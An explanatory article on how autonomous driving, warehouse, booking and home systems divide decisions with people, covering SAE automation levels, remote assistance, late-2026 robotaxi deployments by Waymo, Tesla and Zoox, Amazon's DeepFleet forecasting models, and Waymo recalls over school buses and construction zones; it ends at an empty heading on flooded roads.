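# Autonomous AI in driving, logistics, travel booking and the home, and how people oversee it

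## What it means to hand a task to an autonomous system

Autonomous AI systems are machines and programs that take a goal from a person, or from a company acting for that person, and work out and carry out the steps themselves. Some drive passengers or freight on public roads. Others move goods around warehouses, book trips through a web browser or do chores in the home.

A traveller who tells a taxi driver "Get me to the airport by nine" specifies a place and a time, and relies on the driver to decide how fast to drive, how much to spend, which terminal to use and what to do if the motorway is shut. When software does the driving or the booking, it will act on answers that nobody chose unless engineers settle these questions beforehand or the system stops to ask.

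### Agents, thermostats and chatbots

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself, in software or in the physical world. Researchers disagree about which systems qualify. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a leading AI textbook first published in 1995, count as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches the boiler. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions and settled on a narrower one, which describes agents as systems capable of "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". They treat generality as a matter of degree and include a Waymo car among the four systems they profile,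 although a strict reading of "multiple domains" would exclude a robotaxi because it does only one job.

The thermostat does not choose among actions. It has one reading, one threshold and one switch, and its designer decided in advance what it does at every temperature. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's remark that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. That describes the thermostat, but a self-driving car at a junction meets combinations of vans, cyclists and roadworks that no designer listed.

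A chatbot that only advises falls short in a different way. It may work out that the 7.40 train reaches the airport at 8.35, but the traveller still has to buy the ticket. The same language model can buy the ticket itself if it has a browser and a payment card. It may be no cleverer than before, but its mistakes now cost money, and the traveller may not see them until after the purchase.

Driver-assistance features such as lane centring act on the world continuously, but they leave the job as a whole with a person. The best-known scale in the field describes how much of the job, and which part, stays with that person.

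### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of transport engineers that writes technical standards, sorts driving features into six levels. The current version is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. The levels divide up the work of driving between a person and a system:

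| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road and responds | Who copes when the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Set conditions |
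| 4 | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD) and include the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers designed the system for. An ODD might be motorways in fair weather or the mapped streets of a city centre. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within such conditions, so the term covers only Levels 3 to 5. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only for a moment and then leaves the driving to the driver.

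For the traveller, the most important difference is between Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2 the car holds its lane and its distance from the car in front, but it recognises only some of what can happen on a road. The traveller therefore has to supervise from behind the wheel for the whole trip, ready to brake if the car approaches a bend too fast. At Level 4 the traveller is a passenger, and nobody has to take over within the conditions the system is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International gives the example of a passenger who is asleep when the motorway ends. The system may sound an alert that it is time to drive, and if the passenger doesn't respond, it stops the car by itself.

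At Level 3, the system does all the driving until it alerts the person to take over, then keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so. The person doesn't have to watch the road but must be ready to respond. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it.

A level describes how work is meant to be divided between the system and the user, and is poor evidence of how well either does its part. A Level 4 system need not be more capable than a Level 3 one. Driverless shuttles on enclosed tracks have carried people around airports for decades, and they count as Level 4 because fences keep almost everything unexpected out of their ODD. A Level 3 car on an open road in the rain has a much harder task. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests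 could conclusively establish the level. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore still Level 4 when a safety driver sits at the wheel to watch the automated system and intervene. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the person who will take over.

### One junction, one booking, one suitcase

Suppose the traveller's robotaxi is waiting at 8.20 to turn left across oncoming traffic. Driving software has traditionally worked in four stages, which *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes as perception, prediction, planning and control.

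In the perception stage, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that detects a green light, an oncoming van, a cyclist alongside and a pedestrian at the kerb. Prediction software then estimates where the van, cyclist and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The van will cross the car's path in about three seconds, and the pedestrian might step out. Planning software compares possible paths and rejects any that would cause a collision or break traffic law. Turning now would put the car in front of the van, so the plan is to creep forward and wait. Control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. By then the scene has changed slightly, and the loop begins again. If the van slows to let the car through, the next pass may produce a different plan.

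Some newer systems replace the separate stages with a single trained network. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a network still needs the same capabilities, even though they are implicit. Engineers may find it harder to tell at which stage a mistake began.

A booking agent runs a version of the same loop. It perceives by reading the web page, either as text or as a picture of the screen. It has less to predict than a car does, mainly that one button leads to seat selection and another to payment. It plans a sequence of steps, then clicks, types and pays. If the next page shows that the fare has gone up by forty pounds, it has to plan again. The agent can usually stop for five minutes to ask a question with no harm beyond the delay, whereas a car in the middle of a turn cannot. However,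 buying a non-refundable ticket is often harder to undo than a bad steering command, which a driver can often correct a moment later.

A household robot might be asked to bring the traveller's suitcase down to the front door. Its cameras and joint sensors locate the case, the stairs and the cat. Its software estimates how the case will swing and where the cat will go, plans a grip and a path, and drives the motors. The robot can stop without holding up traffic, but stopping halfway down a staircase with a heavy case is risky.

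### What "by nine" leaves out

Value specification means stating, in code, training, rules or instructions, what a system should pursue and what takes priority when aims conflict. The traveller's sentence specifies only a small part of this, and for driving it specifies less than one might expect. SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort covers manoeuvres such as changing lanes and choosing a speed, and operational effort covers split-second corrections. The driving task that an automated driving system (ADS) performs includes only the tactical and operational parts. The user or the company that dispatches the car makes the strategic choices, including the airport and the nine o'clock deadline, though a ride-hailing fleet may automate some of them.

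So the deadline may never reach the software that decides whether to pull out in front of the van. That software follows priorities that engineers set long before the trip: how to balance progress against caution, when to cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry, and how hard to brake with a passenger on board. In bad traffic, a human driver might ask whether the traveller would rather be late or pay for the toll road, while a driverless car needs either a way to ask or an answer given in advance.

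The booking agent has to fill more gaps in its instructions, and it depends more on the traveller's own words. It has to work out whether "by nine" means at the kerb, at the gate or in the air, and whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket or enter a passport number on a website it has never used before. The robot with the suitcase has to weigh speed against the risk of scratching the floorboards or waking a sleeping child, and the traveller probably mentioned neither risk.

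Designers can write some of these priorities down as fixed rules, such as a spending cap, or let the system learn them in training. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a goal from observed behaviour, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note its use where people's goals are implicit. But nobody can look up a goal learned this way, so people have to watch what the system does to find out what it has learned to pursue.

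Monitoring is gathering and reading evidence of what a system does once it is in use, whether from sensor logs, crash reports or a person watching a screen. Oversight is the arrangement that lets people act on that evidence by refusing an action, stopping the system, taking over or changing its software. A company can log every second of a trip without anyone being able to step in. SAE International makes a similar distinction for drivers, who monitor a system when they check how it is performing and supervise it when they also respond to its mistakes.

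### Four places for a person

How much a system does alone depends partly on what it can do and partly on what its makers allow. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They sketch five versions of a computer-using agent with the same model, tools and request, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user acting as a collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time. A consultant may have no way to take control, and can only pause the agent and send it comments.

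Four roles recur across cars, booking agents and robots. In the first, the traveller acts directly, by driving or typing in the card number, and the system at most helps.

In the second, the person approves each step. A confirmation step is a point at which a software agent must wait for the user's approval before acting, for instance before it pays for the ticket. This suits tasks that can wait. It could not work for steering, where the plan changes faster than anyone could press a button. (The "approver" in Feng and colleagues' scale has a lighter job than the name suggests, since the agent calls on that user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or a risk that needs a green light.)

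Level 2 drivers and safety drivers have to watch the system continuously. It acts without waiting for them, so they must notice a mistake and correct it in time. They can catch an error that the system has missed, but only if they are still paying attention after an hour in which nothing went wrong.

Answering when asked demands much less of the person, who can do something else or help other vehicles until a request arrives. But the system first has to detect that it needs help. If the robotaxi mistakes a flooded underpass for wet tarmac and drives on, the person receives no request.

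Systems also differ in how quickly they let a person take a task back. At Levels 1 to 3, SAE International expects the system to disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay, for example until the car is out of a tight curve, because a sudden handover could cause a crash. Some driverless vehicles have no controls for passengers to use, so passengers can only demand a stop.

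### Stopping, and calling for help

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. If one of the robotaxi's computers fails on the way to the airport, a backup might switch on the hazard lights, steer to the hard shoulder and park. In a worse spot, the car might stop in its lane. Tandon and colleagues reason that a vehicle that moves less is less likely to hit something. Brettin and colleagues avoid calling the result a "safe condition", since a stopped car can still pose more risk than people would accept.

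Often the car is working properly but is stuck. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still steers and brakes itself, and it still has to avoid pedestrians as it passes the bag.

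In remote driving, a distant person directly controls a vehicle's motion, steering and braking in real time, and can overrule the ADS. SAE International does not count it as automation. It also depends far more on the network, because any delay in the video delays the braking. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, observe that robotaxi developers such as Waymo and Zoox have chosen remote assistance, which fits into existing driving software more easily. They argue that remote driving works better at roadworks and crash scenes, because a person can take over the whole task while the vehicle is moving, whereas an assistant generally has to wait until it has stopped. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, so the comparison comes from an interested party, although the technical difference is real. The equivalent for a household robot is teleoperation, in which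 a distant person directly controls the robot.

A remote assistant may give the car a new path or a revised task. Under the SAE definitions, choosing the destination or departure time is a dispatcher's job, even where one employee does both jobs. If a traveller learns that their flight now leaves from another airport, the dispatcher would change the car's destination.

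## Which systems are in use and how much they decide alone

By late 2026, at least three American companies were carrying members of the public in cars with nobody at the wheel: Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet), Tesla, and Zoox (owned by Amazon). In all three services, the passenger names a destination and the automated system drives, which SAE International calls Level 4 automation. The company decides nearly everything else, including which streets the service covers, when it runs, and where an empty car goes next.

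The services differ mostly in scale and in who may ride. Some sell rides to anyone with the app, some carry only staff and their friends, and others appear only on a state register or in a press release that gives a launch date.

### Waymo

Waymo is the largest of the three. In February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). By late October it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie, *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*.

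Waymo aims to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It took eight months to go from about 400,000 to about 500,000, so doubling in the remaining two months would require much faster growth. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February and planned to add more than 20 cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. At the end of October it was still preparing to open in both.

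Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays estimates that Bloomberg compiled for the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin, 200 in Atlanta, and smaller fleets elsewhere, down to a few dozen in San Antonio and Denver. The estimates are second-hand, but their total of somewhat over 3,600 cars is plausible given the 3,000 that Waymo reported in February.

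The operational design domain (ODD) limits which trips a passenger can request. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo enlarged its service areas in five markets by nearly 250 square miles in total in October. The cars can now go down the coast as far as Torrance in Los Angeles and north to La Jolla in San Diego. An ODD can also shrink, as it did in November when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and the company suspended freeway trips in other states as well, according to the L.A. Times in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

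Waymo says that nobody watches its cars continuously and that the driving software can reject a remote assistant's advice. About 70 of these assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time in February.

Filings with the California Public Utilities Commission give some idea of how often Waymo's cars need remote assistance. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the state from July to September 2026. That is about four stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. In September, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, which is roughly seven in ten of its rides nationwide.

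The share of rides that finish without help may not be 96 in 100, because one ride can include several stops and a car can also get stuck with nobody in it. The average ride with a passenger aboard was 4.25 miles long, so if stops are spread evenly across all miles, about two would happen with a passenger aboard in every 100 rides. The filings don't show whether they are. Hubbard notes that the rate per mile stayed flat from one quarter to the next while the number of rides fell, which suggests that the need for help grows with the miles driven rather than the number of rides.

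Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the quarter, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the quarter before. Some of the empty miles were driven to reach the next pickup, but miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%. On those miles no passenger has set a destination, so the company's dispatching determines where the car goes. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may be positioning cars for new territory, or that it spread its cars less efficiently after an earlier freeway pause. It isn't possible to tell from the filings which of these explanations is correct.

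Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of the three companies. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The quarterly figure fits the four million miles a week Waymo reported in February.

### Tesla

Tesla uses two vehicles: an adapted Model Y, which is an ordinary family car, and the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin at the start of September 2026. Federal regulators responded by opening an inquiry into how Tesla had certified it, the L.A. Times reported in *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. Public Cybercab rides began in Dallas on 19 November, Teslarati reported in *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals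 expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), and Tesla has given 10 December as the date for Miami.

Tesla robotaxis have an employee on board in some cities but not in others. Model Ys in Dallas have carried passengers with nobody in the driver's seat since April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still need a safety driver.

Tesla's own safety report leaves the Bay Area out for this reason. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) gives the report's figures for driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026:

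| City | Miles with nobody at the wheel |
|---|---|
| Austin | 2,118,015 |
| Dallas | 608,130 |
| Houston | 225,964 |
| Orlando | 61,053 |
| Tampa | 53,117 |
| Miami | 46,262 |

Tesla's cars drove about 3.1 million miles in nine months. Waymo's fleet was already driving more than that in a single week in February. Tesla's conditions were also fairly easy. Its cars drove 862,000 of their miles at night but only 113,000, under 4%, in rain.

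On 2 December Tesla announced a much larger number, 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether this includes miles with a supervisor on board or testing before paid rides began. If it counts only driverless miles, the fleet must have driven more than twice as far in about six weeks as in the previous nine months. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast, but a change in what Tesla counts would also explain the increase. Until Tesla gives a breakdown, the October figure is the better measure of how far its cars have driven alone.

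Registration counts can overstate how many vehicles are in service. Tesla had 45 Cybercabs on Texas's public register of automated vehicles at the September launch, and 822 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. The next day it added a record 285 Cybercabs, for a total of 1,107. But *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of them. Riders won't have logged every car they saw, so at least 518 Cybercabs were on the road and at most 1,107 were in service.

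In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 registered vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which warns that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. This seems to be true of Waymo's cars too, since Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio total around 500 cars, far fewer than it had registered ten weeks later. Tesla's larger number of registered cars is therefore weak evidence that it carries more people.

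Tesla has also begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription, with the first deliveries planned for December. A private owner would make some of the choices the dispatcher now makes, but could not drive the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's dates deserve some caution. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2025 that the ride service would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026, but the October safety report listed six cities.

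### Zoox

Zoox built its vehicle from scratch as a taxi. It has four seats that face each other, and it can drive in either direction without turning round. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers can't drive it, but they can set the temperature and choose the music on a touchscreen.

Zoox is open to the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than a million riders in the two cities, according to the L.A. Times, in *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). That total counts people since the service began, so it can't be compared with Waymo's weekly rides. In Las Vegas, rides were free for almost a year. Zoox began charging in August 2026, days after the federal road safety agency allowed commercial use of its vehicles, as Reuters reported in *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). The Las Vegas service is limited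 to the Strip, the airport, downtown and the Arts District, and it runs from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m., according to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis expand into downtown Las Vegas and the Arts District*.

Elsewhere Zoox is still running trials. In Atlanta it carries only employees and their family and friends, and it plans an early-rider programme for 2027 (CBS News, *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*). The same restriction applies in Santa Monica, where the vehicles began running in November and a public waiting list will open next year. Days before the Santa Monica launch, Infobae reported in *Uber permite pedir robotaxis de Amazon en Las Vegas sin costo extra* (2026) that Zoox expected to open a commercial service in Los Angeles before the end of 2026.

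Since 16 November, Uber has matched some customers in Las Vegas with a Zoox they did not specifically request. Infobae reports that the Uber app has no button for a Zoox, but a customer who orders an ordinary ride such as an UberX may get one if it is available, at the same price. Customers can raise the odds by switching on autonomous rides in their preferences. Uber also assigns Waymo's cars to customers in Austin and Atlanta. In these cities, Uber's matching software now decides whether a person or a machine will do the driving, a choice that did not arise when all the drivers were human.

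### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon had hundreds of thousands of mobile robots in its warehouses by 2025. On storage floors, they slide under shelving units called pods, lift them and carry them to workstations. On sorting floors, each robot carries one package at a time and uses a small conveyor belt to unload it into the right chute. A central coordinator assigns the tasks. Traffic is the difficulty, because a robot that takes the shortest path may block an aisle that fifty others need.

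*DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four foundation models meant to help with this. Engineers train a foundation model once on a broad task and then adapt it to particular uses. These four were trained to predict what all the robots will do next from what each has just done. The uses Amazon has in mind include forecasting congestion, choosing routes that avoid it, and rescheduling work before a jam forms.

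The researchers treat the floor as a network of points joined by one-way links. They define a robot's state as its position, the direction it faces, its destination and whether it is carrying anything. The robot can move forward some number of points, turn, load or unload, or wait. A model uses a sequence of past states and actions to predict the next sequence of states, actions or both.

The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor they use as input. The robot-centric model uses data on one robot and its surroundings: the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor markers and the 100 nearest objects. The robot-floor model uses the state of every other robot and of the whole floor for each robot. The image-floor model represents the warehouse as a kind of video, with each location as a pixel, and predicts the next frame. The graph-floor model keeps the network of points and links,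 so its structure includes one-way aisles and choke points.

The robot-centric model shows most clearly what such a system learns. Its training minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_t \log p(a_t^i \mid \text{recent surroundings and actions of robot } i)$$

where $a_t^i$ is the action that robot $i$ really took at time $t$. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to what the robots did. This is imitation. The design comes from an earlier type of model, the decision transformer, which also takes in a figure for how much reward is still to come and so can aim for better or worse outcomes. Amazon's researchers left that figure out. The model therefore has no preference for short trips or clear aisles, and if the existing coordinator tends to cause a jam at a certain corner, a good model will predict the jam. Anyone who wants it to prevent the jam has to add that aim afterwards.

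To forecast a minute of traffic, the researchers run the model for all the robots at once and pass the predicted actions to a simple fixed program. The program goes through the robots one by one, and each tries to reserve the points it needs, waiting if another robot has already reserved any of them. This hand-written rule keeps two simulated robots off the same spot, so the trained network only has to predict where each robot will try to go.

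The researchers tested all four models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had held back from training. Each model forecast 60 seconds ahead. One measure was the average distance in metres between the predicted and the real path, after lining the two up in time as well as possible. Another was congestion. For a set of trips, the share of time lost to other robots is

$$\frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free flow}}}{t_{\text{total}}}$$

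where $t_{\text{free flow}}$ is how long the trips would take if robots could pass through one another. The congestion error is the relative difference between the predicted share and the real one.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 | 9.60% |
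| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 | 14.22% |

If robots actually lose 20% of their time to traffic, a 3.4% error would put the forecast at 19.3% or 20.7%, which a planner could use, whereas a 187% error would put it at 57%. The image-floor model's robots also jumped implausibly far from one second to the next. The robot-floor model was best at predicting when robots load and unload, but it needed almost nine times as many parameters as the robot-centric model.

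The researchers conclude that showing every robot the whole floor is wasteful, because local interactions can spread through the forecast by themselves. The table gives only moderate support for this. The researchers acknowledge that the large differences in model size make direct comparison difficult. The robot-centric model also had about seven times as many robot-hours of training data as the robot-floor model. The graph-floor model is stronger evidence, since it came second on position with 13 million parameters and less data than the image-floor model.

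They then trained the two most promising designs at several sizes, and both improved with more data and computing power. The graph-floor model improved regularly enough to extrapolate. The trend suggests that a model with a billion parameters should train on about 6.6 million recorded episodes, which would take a few weeks on a small cluster of chips.

All of these tests measured prediction, and the models made no decisions on the warehouse floor. *DeepFleet* doesn't report a trial in which a model chose routes for real robots, and the researchers write that they "eventually hope" to use the models for more than simulation.

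### Freight, travel and the home

There is less evidence here on driverless lorries, delivery robots and drones, booking software, household robots, and the Chinese robotaxi operators Baidu Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. How each kind of system divides the work with people is still clear enough to show what would count as a service in use.

A driverless lorry makes the same sort of decisions as a robotaxi, but a freight company sets the destination and the deadline. The relevant number is how many lorries haul customers' loads with nobody in the cab, because an observer on board may be able to intervene, and lorries on order are not yet in use. With pavement robots and drones, the customer gives an address, the operator sets the area where the machine can work, and the machine finds its way.

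Software that handles freight quotes and dispatch can commit a company to a price, even though it doesn't move anything itself. An agent that drafts a quote for a clerk to send decides much less than one that sends the quote itself. Similarly, a travel-booking agent may search for flights, fill in the passenger's name and stop at the payment page, or it may have permission to pay. Both could be advertised as agents that "book" trips, so the last step a person must confirm is a better guide to how much the agent decides alone.

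Robot vacuums are the home robots in mass use. They map the rooms, plan their path and return to their charger, while the owner chooses when they run and which areas they must avoid. A voice assistant that turns off a lamp on command decides almost nothing, but one that works out which devices to adjust when someone says "I'm going to bed" is closer to an agent. Makers of humanoid robots promise a far wider range of chores, but pre-orders don't show that any robots have been delivered, and a film of a robot folding laundry isn't evidence of autonomy unless the maker says that nobody was controlling it remotely.

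For the named systems with figures above, the position in late 2026 was this:

| System | What it decides | What a person or company still decides | Status and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | All the driving within its service area, and whether to follow remote advice | Passenger: destination. Remote assistant: advice on request. Company: area, hours and road types | Paid service; over 500,000 rides a week in 15 US metropolitan areas |
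| Tesla Model Y, nobody at the wheel | All the driving within its service area | Passenger: destination. Company: area and hours | Public service in Texas and Florida; 734 registered in Texas |
| Tesla in the Bay Area | The driving, under supervision | Safety driver: when to intervene. Passenger: destination | Service with a person at the wheel |
| Tesla Cybercab | All the driving within its service area | Passenger: destination. Company: area and hours | Public service in Austin and Dallas; 1,107 registered in Texas, at least 518 seen by riders; private sales announced |
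| Zoox | All the driving within its service area | Passenger: destination. Company: area and hours | Public in Las Vegas (paid) and San Francisco, over 1 million riders to date; staff and friends only in Santa Monica and Atlanta |
| Amazon's DeepFleet models | Nothing on the floor in the published tests; they forecast robot movements | Engineers: what to use the forecasts for | Research on data from hundreds of thousands of robots |

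## Conflicting priorities in driving software

A driverless car can recognise everything that matters in a scene and still do the wrong thing. Its planning software is meant to avoid collisions, obey the law, let buses and ambulances through, keep up with traffic and reach the destination. Usually one manoeuvre achieves all of these aims, but when none does, what the car does depends on how the software ranks them.

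A rough test separates bad priorities from other faults. Suppose the planner had received a perfect description of the scene, including what everyone else was about to do. If the car would still have acted wrongly, its priorities are at fault. Otherwise, the fault lies in perception (it missed a cone), prediction (it wrongly expected a parked van to pull out) or memory (it lost track of something it had seen).

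Waymo's safety recalls are the best public material for applying this test. In a software recall, the remedy is an update or a limit on where the cars operate, so no car has to visit a garage. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a standard form, which has a space for the cause. Waymo left that space blank in its filings on school buses, construction zones and flooded roads, so readers have to infer the cause from its descriptions of the defect, the incidents and the remedy.

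### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that one slowed to 5 mph and passed while the arm was still extended. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it described a car with no safety driver that passed the stop arm on one side of a bus while students were on the other.

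Waymo says its software includes features that keep a car from impeding "priority vehicles", among them public buses and school buses. These features predate the fault, and they make sense, since a robotaxi that stops in a city bus's path delays everyone on board. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to the company, a car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

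The cars in Waymo's account were already yielding, so they had evidently recognised the bus, but the error may have been partly in prediction as well as in how the software ranked its priorities. A school bus that is picking up children isn't trying to go anywhere, so if the software estimated that the car was blocking it, the prediction was wrong, and a car that predicted correctly would have stayed where it was. If a city bus really was stuck behind the car, only the ranking was wrong, because the car should have waited anyway. Waymo doesn't say how often each of these happened.

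The repair changed the ranking so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. Waymo doesn't mention undoing the new prediction method, although the update also included other improvements around school buses that Waymo doesn't describe. Correcting only the prediction would have removed the trigger but left the bad ranking in place, and a later release could have exposed it.

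The new ranking was probably not enough. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the repair was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Those cars may have passed buses for the same reason as before, or for a different one, such as misreading the stop arm.

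### How a better prediction method can break a working car

A small calculation shows how an old aim can lie harmless for years and then cause trouble. The numbers are an illustration and not Waymo's design. Suppose a planner controls a car that has stopped near a school bus, and it picks whichever of two options costs less:

$$\text{cost of staying} = 50 \times p_{\text{impede}} \qquad \text{cost of going} = 100 \times p_{\text{illegal}}$$

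Here $p_{\text{impede}}$ is the estimated probability that the car is in a priority vehicle's way, and $p_{\text{illegal}}$ is the estimated probability that driving on would be an illegal pass. Suppose the software estimates $p_{\text{illegal}}$ at 0.2, perhaps because the bus is at an angle and its stop arm is hard to see. The penalty for driving on is then 20.

| Estimated chance of impeding | Cost of staying | Cost of going | What the car does |
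|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (old prediction method) | 2.5 | 20 | Stays |
| 0.40 (tipping point) | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 0.60 (new prediction method) | 30 | 20 | Goes |

The weights are the same in the top row and the bottom one. An engineer who reviewed them would find them in the right order, because an illegal pass carries twice the penalty of impeding traffic. But that order holds only when the software assigns both the same probability, and a 60% chance of impeding traffic outweighs a 20% chance of an illegal pass. Tests with the old prediction method would not have exposed the problem, because staying scored much better than passing.

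Engineers could repair this planner in three ways. They could lower the estimate of impeding back to 0.05. They could improve the reading of the stop arm, so that $p_{\text{illegal}}$ rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the cost of going rises to 90. Or they could raise the weight on an illegal pass. If they raise it above 250, the car stays even when the estimate of impeding is 1, because the cost of going is then more than 50. Raising the weight is the closest to what Waymo describes. It guards against any future change in how the software estimates impeding, but not against a failure to detect the bus, since no weight makes a difference if $p_{\text{illegal}}$ is close to zero.

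In this example the car goes partly because its detection of the bus is uncertain. With the original weights, a car that detected the stop arm with certainty would never go, because the penalty would be 100 for going and at most 50 for staying. Worse weights would cause a failure even with perfect detection. If impeding had a weight of 150, the car would drive past the bus whenever the estimated chance of impeding was above two-thirds.

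Waymo doesn't say in its filings whether its planner uses weights like these, fixed rules or a trained network. A trained network can make the same trade-off without a 50 or a 100 in its code, so engineers have to retrain the network or add a rule on top to change the trade-off.

### Construction zones

The incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened in two places, and their causes may differ. In Phoenix in April 2026, six cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the signs. By the test above, this is an error of perception, because a car can't prioritise a closure it hasn't recognised.

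On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo put this down to the software wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The software may therefore have detected the closure and entered anyway, missed it, or done some of each. Waymo also doesn't say which hazards it means. One possibility is that traffic was squeezing together where lanes ended, and the software gave most weight to distance from other vehicles, so it chose the closed lane because it was empty.

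A passenger's account is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Elliot Slade, who was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that the trouble began when the lanes merged and cars came in from all sides. He said there were construction signs and lights, and the car sped up. Police chased the car before it left the freeway for a residential area. The car may have sped up to get clear of the merging traffic, or because its software classified the lane as open road.

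Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones and also gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, so it is still unclear which fault was responsible. It may have found both faults, or it may have fixed both because it couldn't tell them apart. Waymo also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This is useful whichever fault was responsible, because a car can slow down before it has confirmed that it is in one. By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

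### Flooded roads

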